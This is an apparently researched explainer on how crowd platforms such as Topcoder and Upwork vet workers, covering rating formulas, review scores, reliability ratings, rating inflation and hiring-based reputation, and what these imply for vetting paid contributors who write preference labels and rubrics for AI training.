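# Worker reputation and qualification tests in crowdsourced software work as a model for vetting AI training-data contributors

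## How crowd platforms and AI developers use paid contributors

Crowdsourced work is paid work that an organisation offers, through an online platform, to a large pool of people it does not employ and has mostly never met. A *worker* does tasks for money, and a *requester* is the client who posts the tasks and accepts or rejects the results. A requester with ten thousand images to label, or a program to write, cannot interview every potential worker. Platforms instead built other ways to vet workers, including scores that summarise past work, entry tests, hidden questions with known answers, and minimum acceptance rates.

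AI developers now buy human work in much the same way. They pay people to write example answers for a chatbot, choose the better of two responses and write marking schemes, then train language models on the results. Much of this work passes through *data vendors*, companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit and manage the people and sell their output to the developers. A *contributor* is anyone who does paid tasks through a platform or a vendor, including crowd workers. AI developers and their vendors use the crowd platforms' tools for deciding whom to trust. Those tools developed around work that somebody could check, and they may not suit work that is much harder to check.

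### A software task, from posting to payment

*A Hybrid Simulation Model for Open Software Development Processes* (2021) defines crowdsourced software development as specified work that an organisation gives to outside specialists, usually a large and undefined group, through an open call. The organisation still has to specify the task and fit the result into its own software.

A company that wants a web page where customers can track repairs, for example, can take the job to Topcoder, where programmers compete for prizes. The company writes a description, attaches any files and sets a deadline. Topcoder's *Work FAQs* recommends allowing a full working week for a task of 10 to 15 hours, since most members have other jobs and can spare only two to four hours a day. An AI assistant suggests a price based on current market rates and data from more than 10,000 earlier competitions, which the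 company can change. The company pays at launch, and Topcoder refunds the money if no submission meets the requirements.

According to Topcoder's *The Challenge Model*, architects from the community first divide a larger project into small units, then run a separate competition, or "challenge", for each.

Members then browse the open challenges and register for the ones they like. They can see who else has registered and each rival's rating, which presumably discourages some of them. Once anyone has registered, the company can no longer change the description or the deadline, so that everybody works to the same terms. Submissions must meet every requirement in the specification. Topcoder also expects clean, modular code, with documentation that lets someone else deploy and verify it.

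*Impact of Task Cycle Pattern on Project Success in Software Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the next step, a peer review in which experts and experienced workers score each submission. The award usually goes to the top one or two. Reviewers use a fixed scorecard for code, but Topcoder lets the customer choose between designs, such as different looks for the same web page, because several may meet the customer's needs and the choice is then a matter of taste.

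Topcoder splits the first prize of a development challenge into 75% and 25%, and the winner forfeits the 25% if they don't support the code for 15 days after the challenge ends. Before withdrawing any money, a member must also file a tax form, set up a payment method and pass an identity check.

In this story, trust depends mostly on the product. The company could run the code for its web page and reviewers could score it, so the company never had to judge the person who wrote it. The payment rules place the identity check at withdrawal, after the work is done, and the retained 25% gives the winner a reason to stay helpful for another two weeks.

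### A preference label, from prompt to trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. After this training it may reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful material, so developers train it further. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, people rank a model's responses. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same item. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any response. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the language model further.

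A user might ask a language model what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit. The model produces two responses. Response A explains how to make a written demand and when to go to court. Response B is shorter and friendlier but gets a legal deadline wrong. A contributor judges both against written instructions and picks A. The record of that choice, called a *preference label*, is a single bit, even if the contributor spent ten minutes on it.

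The reward model has to return a number for each response, yet no contributor ever supplied one. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, while a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

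Training uses the same formula to infer scores from contributors' choices. For each label, the training program calculates the probability that the current scores give to the contributor's choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise it. Formally, it minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all labels. Suppose the reward model currently gives A 1.2 and B 0.2. The contributor's choice of A then had a predicted probability of 73%, so the loss is 0.31 and the adjustment is mild. If the contributor had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31, and the push on the gap between the scores would have been about 2.7 times as strong, in the opposite direction. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore have the strongest effect on them, whether the contributor was insightful or careless.

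The formula has no term for the rater's identity, which matters for vetting. The best-fitting gap is one point whether 73 out of 100 contributors prefer A or a single contributor picks A on 73 days out of 100. Honest disagreement, inattention and changes of mind all affect this gap, and nobody can separate them afterwards without a record of who gave which label and when.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. No person needs to read these responses. The contributor's judgment on the landlord question has become a small part of a general scoring rule, which the developer applies to subjects the contributor never saw. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and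 train the language model directly on the preference data.

Code can usually be checked by running it, but whether a contributor's label is correct depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. Coyne separates three possibilities. The rater may be standing in for the designers, in which case a label is right when the designers would have given it. The rater may be supplying evidence, either about a fact, such as a legal deadline, or about what the community thinks. Or the rater may have some authority of their own, as a member of a representative group whose preferences ought to count. A developer who wants stand-ins can overrule a contributor who disagrees, but one who wants representatives should not, and should not expect the raters to agree with one another. Coyne complains that developers rarely make explicit which of these they have in mind.

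### What contributors do in 2026

Contributors now do many jobs besides choosing between two responses. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for an investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine, which also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The investigation traces the change to a worry that chatbots trained on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No such check exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers began paying professionals to write checks for that kind of work.

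The result is the *rubric*, a detailed list of what a good response must contain. For the landlord question, it might include "states the correct deadline" and "tells the user to put the demand in writing". Some of the contributors Dzieza met write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some use rubrics to mark chatbot responses. Others write *demonstrations*, ideal responses for a model to imitate, and may have to spell out each step of the reasoning behind them. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then the criteria that made the answers ideal. A single task took hours, and other contributors reviewed the finished work.

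Developers often want only tasks that current models fail, so contributors must first find a weakness. In one elaborate version, Mercor puts lawyers, consultants or bankers into teams that simulate the work of an imaginary firm. Each team gets email, calendar and chat accounts and produces a hundred or more documents about, for instance, a mining company considering a move into data centres. A different team then uses the documents to write problems that a model working inside the simulated firm fails to solve.

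Coding tasks have similarly moved from writing code towards judging it. Mercor's recruitment listing *Senior/Staff Code Review Experts* is for people who can flag model-written code that would pass review but fail in production because of heavy traffic, poor error handling or running costs. *Scenario Reviewer*, a Mercor advertisement reposted by ByeByeOffice, offers $80 to $105 an hour for a separate job auditing the characters, simulated environments and tasks that other contributors designed, including for faulty data formats. Mercor also recruits generalists. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), by the science journalist John Horgan, reproduces a recruiting email he received from Mercor in November for work writing prompts and reference answers and grading a model's general reasoning.

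Paid work on AI training is a large business. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each, according to a New York Times article that ran in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Scale AI claims more than 700,000 contributors with degrees. Older freelance companies have also entered the business. Toptal's *Top-MC Benchmark Released, Exposes Frontier Model Limitations in Management Consulting* (2026) presents ExpertCrowd, the company's platform for training and improving AI models.

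Advertised pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 openings, nearly all remote, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The median for coding roles was $60, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs*. Recruiters have offered lawyers as much as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). For law, medicine and finance together, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24.

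These are advertised rates from a site that earns commission on some sign-ups, so they are weak evidence of what contributors earn. One contributor in Dzieza's account lost her first project within days of starting, when Mercor paused and then cancelled it. A later project was almost identical but harder, and it paid $8 an hour less.

One contributor working through a vendor never learned whose model she was training, because managers spoke only of "the client". The developer, in turn, had to rely heavily on the vendor's word that it had chosen its contributors well. On Topcoder, by contrast, members can look up one another's ratings.

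### Four tools and four questions

A *reputation score* is a number that summarises a contributor's past results, and platforms use it to predict future ones. For example, a Topcoder rating rises and falls with a member's record in competition.

A *qualification test* is one that a contributor must pass before starting paid work. Mercor's includes a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which candidates can retake up to three times, according to Contrary Research.

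A *gold question* is a task with a known answer that the requester or vendor mixes into ordinary work. Contributors are not supposed to recognise gold questions, so the requester or vendor uses their accuracy on these questions to estimate their accuracy on the rest of their work.

A worker's *approval rate* is the share of their submitted tasks that requesters accepted. An *approval threshold* is the minimum approval rate a requester requires for a task. A threshold of 90% excludes a worker with 85 acceptances from 100 submissions, regardless of why the other 15 were not accepted.

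Crowd platforms and data vendors need these vetting tools to determine whether a contributor is who they claim to be, can do the work, will do it in good faith, and will continue to meet all three conditions.

Verifying identity comes first because scores and test results are tied to an account, and the platform can only assume who is using it. Someone can pass an interview and then give the login to another person. One person can also open twenty accounts and pose as twenty independent participants, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Training a reward model on data from those accounts would give one person's opinion the weight of twenty.

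Ability is relatively easy to judge in software work because the submission itself is evidence. For preference labels, someone must first decide what counts as a right answer. A vendor that scores its raters against the developer's own labels selects people who judge as the developer does. This makes sense if the raters are meant to stand in for the developer, but it is counterproductive if the developer wants a cross-section of the public.

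A capable contributor can still act in bad faith, for example by clicking through a hundred comparisons without reading them. Gold questions can catch this as long as they stay hidden. It is harder to judge a rater who keeps giving unexpected labels, because that person may be careless or may be careful but hold an unusual view. Coyne lists whether to drop such raters from the pool among the choices a developer has to make.

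All four tools measure past work, and the conditions under which a contributor earned a good record may not last. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described projects on which the demands grew while the time limits and pay shrank. Someone who worked carefully before such changes may not do so afterwards. A person's judgement can also shift when the terms stay the same. *Rater drift* is a change over time in how the same person judges the same kind of item, and a vendor that tests people only when they join cannot detect it.

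## Topcoder: ratings earned on software that can be tested

Topcoder recalculates a member's rating after every contest they enter, so the rating stays current for as long as they compete. Conditions for a reputation score are also about as favourable here as anywhere in crowd work, because much of the evidence behind the rating comes from running members' code.

Topcoder members have a separate rating for each kind of contest. In algorithm contests, everyone gets the same short programming problems, and a computer checks their programs' answers on test inputs. In software contests, members produce designs or code for a paying client, and reviewers score the results. Topcoder has published, step by step, how it calculates ratings for the algorithm contests.

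### From contest result to rating

According to Topcoder's *Algorithm Competition Rating System*, the platform keeps each coder's rating, volatility and number of previous ratings. Volatility measures how erratic the coder's results have been.

After a contest, the program works out how likely each entrant was to beat each of the others. The calculation treats a coder's performance on the day as a random draw from a bell curve, centred on the coder's rating and with the volatility as its standard deviation. The gap between two coders' performances then follows a bell curve too, which gives

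P(coder 1 beats coder 2) = ½ × [1 + erf((R1 − R2) / √(2(V1² + V2²)))]

R1 and R2 are the ratings, V1 and V2 are the volatilities, and erf is the error function, which is used to find areas under a bell curve. For example, if two coders are rated 1500 and 1200 and both have a volatility of 300, the rating gap is 300 and the square root is 600. Since erf(0.5) is about 0.52, the stronger coder wins with a probability of about 0.76. If both had a volatility of only 100, the same gap would raise her probability of winning to about 0.98.

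Adding up these probabilities gives an expected rank. Suppose the coder rated 1500 enters a contest against nine coders rated 1200, all with volatility 300. Each of the nine has a 24% chance of finishing ahead of her, so on average 2.16 of them will, and her expected rank is 3.16. *Analyzing rating formulas*, a user's post on the rival contest site Codeforces, does the same arithmetic and notes that expected rank depends on who else enters as well as on the coder's own rating.

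The program then converts the expected and actual ranks to positions on a bell curve, so that climbing from second to first in a field of 100 counts for much more than climbing from 51st to 50th. It scales the difference between the two positions by a "competition factor", which depends on the ratings and volatilities of everyone in the contest. The result is a "performed as" rating, roughly the rating that would have made the actual rank unsurprising.

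A coder's new rating is a weighted average of the old rating and the "performed as" rating. The weight on the latest contest shrinks as the coder's record grows, so a bad result lowers a beginner's rating more than a veteran's. Topcoder reduces the weight by a further 10% for ratings between 2000 and 2500 and by 20% above 2500. A cap limits how much a single contest can change a rating. The program also updates the coder's volatility, which rises after surprising results and falls after predictable ones.

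The program first rates the existing members as if the newcomers had not taken part, and then rates the newcomers against the whole field. This also prevents someone from raising their main account's rating by opening ten new accounts and losing on purpose with all of them, at least in the new accounts' first contest.

*An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches* (Batty 2019, since revised to cover matches up to May 2024) compares Topcoder's ratings with an alternative based on Elo, the chess rating system, that has no volatility term. In the regular algorithm contests that Topcoder ran from 2001 to 2024, the alternative predicted the ranking better in 86.5% of 2,182 rounds. Batty tuned it on the same matches, which overstates its accuracy, but a formula with three settings can overfit more than 800,000 individual results only slightly.

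The difference in accuracy was modest, however. Topcoder's predicted ranks were typically off by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 1.7 for the alternative. A coder whom Topcoder expected to finish tenth might come sixth or eighteenth. The error was largest in a member's first contest, at a factor of 2.1, when Topcoder knew nothing about the person. It averaged 1.6 over the next six. A few contests therefore seem to be enough to make the rating useful, though it remains a rough guide to any single result.

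Ebtekar and Liu (2021) point out in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* that players can exploit Topcoder's volatility term to gain by losing deliberately. The win-probability formula shows one way this could work. A terrible result raises a coder's volatility, which pulls her predicted chances of winning towards 50%. If the coder rated 1500 doubled her volatility to 600, her predicted chance of beating a rival rated 1200 would fall from 76% to 67%. Her next win would then be more surprising and earn her more points. The best-known case of players doing this comes from the game Pokémon Go, which used a similar system.

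### Review scores and reliability

Software built for a client goes through peer review instead. *Money, Glory and Cheap Talk* (Archak, 2010) describes how this worked in the 2000s. Three reviewers graded each submission on criteria including technical correctness, the clarity of the documentation and how easily someone could extend the code. Contestants could appeal but could not see their rivals' scores until the appeals were over. The average of the three scores decided the placings.

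A submission needed at least 75 points out of 100 to earn any prize. Archak's data cover 1,966 design contests, in which members submitted a technical plan, and 1,722 development contests, in which they wrote code that followed a plan. Of the 5,113 designs, 83% scored at least 75, as did 80% of the 7,602 code submissions.

Topcoder measured commitment separately. Anyone could register for a contest and then submit nothing, so Topcoder gave members who had registered for at least 15 contests a *reliability rating*, the share of their last 15 registrations that ended in a submission scoring 75 or more. A member with passing submissions in 12 of the 15 had a reliability of 80%, enough to earn a bonus on any prize. The bonus could be up to a fifth of the first prize. Only about 20% of the contestants in Archak's sample qualified.

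It makes sense to keep the two ratings separate, because a single average would hide the difference between a programmer's skill and their reliability when someone very talented registers for everything and finishes little. The reliability rating is also based on recent contests, so a member who becomes unreliable can't keep a high rating because of work from three years ago.

### What a high rating predicts

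Topcoder groups its members into colour bands by rating. For each band, *An Empirical Investigation of Worker Clusters in TopCoder* (Saremi, Shamszare and colleagues, 2022) gives the chance of a qualified submission and the share of workers in the study's own data. Those data cover 8,108 workers and about 4,900 tasks between January 2014 and February 2015.

| Colour band | Rating | Share of workers | Chance of a qualified submission |
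|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | below 900 | 90.02% | 25% |
| Green | 900 to 1200 | 2.88% | 45% |
| Blue | 1200 to 1500 | 5.39% | 39% |
| Yellow | 1500 to 2200 | 1.54% | 60% |
| Red | above 2200 | 0.16% | 60% |

The rating clearly separates the ends of the scale but works less well in the middle, where green workers did slightly better than the blue workers ranked above them. Red workers did no better than yellow ones. Nine in ten workers are grey, so a client can learn little about most workers from their band except that they have not proved themselves.

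Archak found a more orderly pattern in review scores. He grouped design contestants by their rating band just before each contest, and each band scored reliably higher than the one below. In a simple regression, an extra 1,000 rating points was associated with a review score 9.3 points higher, nearly a full standard deviation.

Archak then tested one possible explanation, that a high rating is addictive and people work harder to protect it. He controlled for fixed differences between individuals and looked only at short-term fluctuations in each person's rating. The effect fell to about four points, and he could no longer distinguish it from zero. Experience didn't predict scores either, once he had dropped everyone's first five contests. The rating seems mostly to identify people who do consistently better work, but Archak could not tell whether they are more skilled or care more. The distinction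 matters little to a client who wants one working component, but skill and care may respond very differently to a pay cut.

Archak estimated that an extra $1,000 of prize money raised a submission's score by 6 to 10 points, and that every ten extra requirements in the specification lowered it by about 1.2 points. Scores therefore depend partly on the job, which is a reason to compare workers only with others who did the same job.

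Saremi and colleagues tried to improve on the rating by looking at which workers tend to enter the same contests. They linked the 2,259 workers who had registered for at least one task and applied a standard clustering algorithm, which split the network into four clusters. Submission rates varied between the clusters in ways that the rating did not predict. In one cluster, grey workers submitted nothing and yellow workers had the highest rate, at 13%. In another, grey workers reached 17% and yellow workers only 2%. Green workers in the smallest cluster, which had the highest proportion of grey members, had the highest rate overall, at 45%.

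If these figures are right, a rating predicts the quality of someone's work much better than whether they will deliver it, which would support Topcoder's decision to measure reliability separately. However, the paper reports a success rate of 72% and a valid-submission rate of 6% for blue workers in one cluster. By the paper's definitions, a worker cannot win more often than they make a valid submission, so the reported success rates cannot be what the paper defines them to be. This casts some doubt on the related measures.

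### Registering early to scare off rivals

Archak showed that strong contestants take advantage of the public list of registrants and their ratings. If registration order were unrelated to rating, the highest-rated entrant would register first in half of two-person contests. This happened in 92 of 153, or 60%. It also happened in 52% of three-person contests, instead of the expected 33%, and in 47% of four-person contests, instead of 25%.

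Registering early helps strong contestants because it deters other strong ones. For a given project, each extra point in the highest rating among registrants so far was associated with a drop of about half a point in the next registrant's rating. Archak calls this "cheap talk", a term from economics for nonbinding messages that senders lose nothing by sending. Contestants could register without submitting, and most had reliability ratings too low for them to lose a bonus by doing so. The pattern remained when he excluded the contestants who did have a bonus at stake.

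He also estimated that, in a contest with a first prize of $1,000 and a second prize of $500, each rating point added about 13.5 cents to expected winnings, purely from weaker opposition. The 700 points between the bottom of the yellow band and the bottom of the red were therefore worth $94.50 per contest. The estimate is deliberately low because it assumes that contestants don't relax when their rivals are weaker.

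A much larger dataset contains signs of the same behaviour. Stol, Caglayan and Fitzgerald (2017), in *Competition-Based Crowdsourcing Software Development*, analysed 13,602 successful Topcoder competitions over ten years and looked for the effect of "crowd killers", members whose number of past wins was more than three standard deviations above the mean. Each additional crowd killer who registered was associated with about 0.67 fewer submissions, after controlling for the number of registrants. That difference is not trivial, since the average competition received only three submissions, but the presence of crowd killers explains very little of the variation between competitions. The result is a correlation, and crowd killers may simply prefer tasks that few people can finish.

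Saremi and colleagues also report that 70% to 85% of the people competing against higher-rated workers came from the lower bands, which they read as a sign that strong workers seek out easy competition. But grey and green workers made up 74% to 83% of each cluster, so strong workers would have met about as many of them by registering at random.

This may not harm the client, who gets fewer submissions but probably a good one. Archak conjectures that early registration spreads talent more evenly, because strong contestants avoid wasting effort on the same task, though he did not measure the effect on clients. His results do show that a public rating changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Members choose contests partly based on one another's ratings, and the results of those contests then determine their next ratings.

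### One client's 44 competitions

Stol and colleagues also interviewed staff at a large technology company, which they call TechPlatform Inc., that had used Topcoder to build the front end of a web application. The company ran more than fifty competitions, of which 44 succeeded. The work was good by Topcoder's own measure, as the best submission in each successful competition scored at least 78, and three scored 100.

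The company's staff were less impressed. They had five days to accept or reject each piece of work as a whole, which was often too little time to test it properly. They tended to accept everything, including work with defects, because they worried that rejections would discourage developers from entering future competitions. Client acceptance was therefore a poor measure of quality, even for software and a client with the technical skill to judge it. Topcoder's ratings avoid this problem because they depend on contest results, not client acceptance.

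Some defects came from the limits of the tests. The company's back-end system was not ready in time, so in most of the development competitions the crowd's code ran against simple stand-ins. Staff feared that code that worked with the stand-ins would fail with the real system. They eventually gave contestants a downloadable virtual machine with a sample of the core application, and example code that met the standard they wanted. They also ran seven competitions just to produce test suites. Even so, some bugs that one developer had fixed came back when another later worked on the same code.

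Making the work checkable was expensive. The company wrote 1,061 pages of specifications for the 44 competitions, about 24 pages each, and believed it would have needed almost no extra documents to do the job in-house. Each competition cost about $7,200 on average, excluding a monthly platform fee of $30,000. First prizes made up less than a sixth of that $7,200. Reviewing cost about $800 per competition, roughly two-thirds of the average first prize.

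Clients also had few submissions to choose from. The 44 competitions attracted 904 registrations but only 106 submissions, from 37 people. Ten competitions received a single submission, so the client had to rely entirely on the pass mark. Participation was also low across the wider platform. Of the 20,747 members in the full dataset who registered for at least one competition, 4,516 (22%) ever submitted anything, and the most active 15% of those submitters made about 80% of the submissions. Topcoder had more than a million registered members, but it had a long record of finished work for only a few hundred of them.

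### Screening programmers who have no rating

Requesters who hire programmers outside Topcoder usually have no contest record to look at. They commonly use a short qualification test instead, with questions about code that any programmer can answer quickly and that other people will probably get wrong. The test only needs to screen out people who claim a skill they lack, not rank programmers. If people take it at home, it works only if they answer without help.

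Language models have undermined that assumption. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimated a Codeforces rating for OpenAI's model o3 from its results on past contests, and concluded that it would rank among the top 200 active participants. Newer models are considerably better. Anyone with access to a model that can solve problems written for experts can use it to answer questions that every working programmer finds easy, so passing an unsupervised quiz no longer shows that a candidate can program.

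A contest rating earned in 2015 is evidence of a person's own skill, but one earned this year may reflect a person and a model working together. A client who wants a working web page may not mind, because they can test the page. But a data vendor whose customer is paying for human judgement needs to know what the contributor can do without the model, and it can no longer learn that from finished code.

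### When a rating is worth trusting

Topcoder's rating is most informative where a computer does the checking. A program that gives the wrong answer fails regardless of who wrote it or what reviewers and rivals think of it. The algorithm contests come close to fully automatic checking. In the software contests, reviewers also score qualities such as clear documentation, on which reasonable people can differ, and the experience of TechPlatform Inc. suggests that a client can be unhappy with highly scored work. Preference labels are even further from automatic checking because they can't be run like a program.

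In algorithm contests, Topcoder also compares coders only with others who had the same problem set, so nobody can build up a rating by collecting easy questions, the way a worker can build up an approval rate by doing a thousand trivial tasks. A data vendor could copy this fairly cheaply by giving some of the same items to many raters and comparing them on those items alone, although it would still have to decide what counts as a good answer.

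Finally, a good record is hard to replace. A red-band coder who is caught cheating and has to open a new account loses years of results, the ability to deter rivals, and any reliability bonus until after 15 more registrations. This gives her a strong reason to behave. A grey coder rated 700 has no such reason, because new members start at 1200 by convention and he can abandon his account without losing anything. He faces the identity check at withdrawal only if he wins money.

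## Upwork: client ratings that rise and newcomers who cannot start

Topcoder can rank programmers because they compete on the same problems. On Upwork, a freelance marketplace formerly called oDesk, each client hires for a different job, and there is no common test. A worker's reputation depends mostly on feedback from past clients. Clients have reasons to be generous in their feedback, and a worker who has had no clients has no feedback at all.

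### How clients' opinions become a score

In *Reputation Inflation* (2020), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied ratings on a large online labour market. They don't name the platform, but its six rating categories and its confidential question to clients match those Upwork has described on its help pages.

When a contract ends, the client gives the worker one to five stars in each of six categories. Skills and quality of work count for 20% each, while availability, adherence to schedule, communication and cooperation count for 15% each. The worker's reputation is the average across completed jobs, weighted by what each job paid. Someone with five stars for a $2,000 job and two stars for a $100 job has an average of 4.86, so a low rating on a small job barely affects it. The profile shows a lifetime score and, more prominently, a score for the last six months.

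Upwork had already blocked the most obvious form of revenge, in which a worker answers a bad rating with another bad rating. Client and worker have 14 days to rate each other, and neither sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the time has run out.

Upwork also gives workers a Job Success Score, which it describes as successful contract outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. A worker with 17 successes and 3 failures would score 70%. Upwork calculates the score over 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the highest. A worker whose last six months went badly can therefore keep a higher score if earlier successes offset the recent failures in the 24-month figure.

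### Higher scores for the same work

The average rating on the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose on four other marketplaces, including a rival labour platform and a home-sharing site.

Ratings may have risen because workers improved or because the platform became better at matching them with clients. The other possibility is *reputation inflation*, a rise in average ratings without a matching rise in quality. To tell these explanations apart, Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of clients' satisfaction that clients had less reason to exaggerate.

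The platform had begun asking clients whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to the worker or to other clients. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", although fewer than 4% of public ratings in the same period were three stars or lower. Of the clients who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost no clients gave a poor public rating while saying privately that they would rehire the worker. In June 2014 the platform switched to a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private score fell, while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly.

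To study the longer trend, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that clients write alongside their star ratings. They trained a text model on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter to predict star ratings from the wording, then applied it to later comments. The average rating rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the comments. Changes in the comments therefore don't explain 0.61 stars, or about 68% of the rise. With a second model, trained on 10,555 comments from the middle of the period, the unexplained share was 57%.

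These estimates assume that clients' words meant much the same throughout. The true share of the rise due to lower standards is higher if written praise also became inflated, and lower if clients became more reserved in writing for some unrelated reason. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, which also suggests that standards fell. Ratings rose among first-time clients, experienced workers, cheap jobs and expensive jobs, so a change in the mix of users or tasks is unlikely to explain the trend. The exact share is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards.

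### Why clients avoid bad ratings

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) cite surveys in another version of the paper in which some clients said they feared retaliation and others said they did not want to harm the worker. A worker who can't retaliate with a rating can still complain, criticise the client elsewhere or refuse to work for them again.

The paper turns this into a small model. A client whose job went badly gets some benefit, b, from telling the truth. A bad rating lowers the worker's next wage by Δw, and the client bears a fraction, c, of that loss, through guilt or fear of trouble. The client gives a good rating anyway if

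b ≤ c × Δw

The wage penalty for a bad rating depends on how honestly other clients rate. Suppose half of all workers succeed at 80% of jobs, the other half succeed at 20%, and pay matches a worker's expected success rate. If every client is honest, a good rating implies a 68% chance of success on the next job and a bad rating implies 32%, so the penalty is 36 points. If almost no clients are honest, nearly everyone has a good rating. A good rating then implies only about a 50% chance of success, while a bad one still implies 32%, so the penalty shrinks to about 18 points.

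This doesn't fit well with the paper's main explanation for the long rise, that a bad score does more damage as ratings go up. In the simple model it does less damage, and scores rise only because clients start out honest and some then find honesty too burdensome. An extension in the paper's appendix fits that explanation better. It assumes that clients always report disastrous work but sometimes forgive work that is merely poor. A bad rating then increasingly identifies the worst workers, so it does more damage to anyone who gets one.

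In March 2015 the platform began to publish each worker's average private score, which allowed a better test. It updated the average only after every five new ratings, so workers could not tell who had given which score. Clients who feared only retaliation therefore had no reason to change how they rated. Yet private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The gap between the actual score and the score predicted from the comments grew by an average of 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, only about 8% of a standard deviation, but it was still widening month by month.

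Filippas and colleagues conclude that many clients don't want to hurt the person they are rating. They acknowledge that workers may instead have begun telling clients how much the private score now mattered. Either way, anonymity did not keep clients rating honestly once the scores had consequences.

Upwork has since stopped asking for private feedback, the kind of measure that exposed the rating inflation. According to Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*, only public feedback remains, though clients can add a private note to the worker.

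Clients cannot correct for rating inflation, because ratings have a ceiling. Once most workers reach it, no adjustment can recover the differences between them. Filippas and colleagues estimate that differences between workers could not explain 32% of the variation in ratings in 2007 and 70% in 2016, assuming that the spread of ability among workers stayed the same.

### The first job

New workers on Upwork have no Job Success Score. According to Upwork's *When will I get a JSS*, the score appears only after a worker has had at least two contract outcomes within 24 months and has worked for at least two clients. Newcomers must therefore persuade two clients to hire them without a score.

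The economist Amanda Pallais argues in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014) that clients will hire too few newcomers. The first client takes the risk of a bad hire, but everyone else can learn from the public rating that client leaves. Suppose that trying a newcomer costs a client $50 more, on average, than hiring someone with a record. If half of newcomers turn out to be good, and discovering a good one is worth $200 to the worker and later clients, the trial is worth $100 to them on average. The client who would have to pay the extra $50 gets none of that benefit.

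The newcomer could cover the $50 by charging less, but few do, according to Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*. The novices they surveyed believed clients would see a low wage as a sign of low quality, and were also unsure of their own abilities.

Pallais tested her argument by hiring 952 randomly selected workers through an online marketplace and giving them either a coarse or a detailed public evaluation. Hiring them substantially improved their later employment outcomes, and a detailed evaluation helped more than a coarse one. Because she chose the workers at random, picking the best applicants cannot explain the first result. Practice alone cannot explain the benefit either, because both groups had done a job for her and differed only in how much other clients could learn about it.

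The problem may get worse as established workers collect more ratings. *Reputation systems and recruitment in online labor markets* describes evidence that reputation systems tend towards winner-takes-all hiring, in which differences in reputation no longer match differences in ability.

### Scores from hiring decisions

Clients may rate workers generously, but they have to be more selective when hiring. Daltayanni and de Alfaro (2014) used this difference in *WorkerRank*, a method that calculates reputation from how clients respond to job applications. It ranks six responses, from hiring and interviewing an applicant down to hiding or rejecting the application. It then treats each pair of applicants for a job as players in a chess match, and the one who received the better response wins.

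Suppose four equally rated people apply for a job. The client hires one, interviews another and rejects two. The hired applicant wins all three matches and scores 3 points, the interviewed one scores 2, and the rejected two draw with each other and score half a point each. Each applicant's expected score was 1.5, so their ratings change in proportion to +1.5, +0.5, −1 and −1. As on Topcoder, applicants gain more for beating higher-rated rivals.

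The method also gives less weight to clients whose choices disagree with the general ranking. This reduces the effect of careless decisions but discounts clients who notice talent others have missed.

Daltayanni and de Alfaro calculated WorkerRank scores from a year of oDesk applications and used them to predict whom clients would hire in the following week. WorkerRank scored a hired applicant above an unsuccessful one about 61% of the time, compared with 54% for star ratings. The share of an applicant's past applications that had led to a job predicted hiring no better than chance. On mean average precision, which rewards a ranking for putting hired applicants near the top, WorkerRank scored 0.29 and star ratings 0.24. Adding star ratings to WorkerRank raised its score only to 0.30.

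The method also scored newcomers much faster. More than 75% of new workers had a WorkerRank score within a week of joining, while fewer than 1% had a client rating. After 12 weeks, the figures were 95% and at most 5%. *On Assigning Implicit Reputation Scores in an Online Labor Marketplace* (Daltayanni, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2013) described an earlier design with similar coverage, but it predicted hiring only about as well as star ratings, or slightly better. The case for using hiring decisions is therefore stronger on speed than on accuracy.

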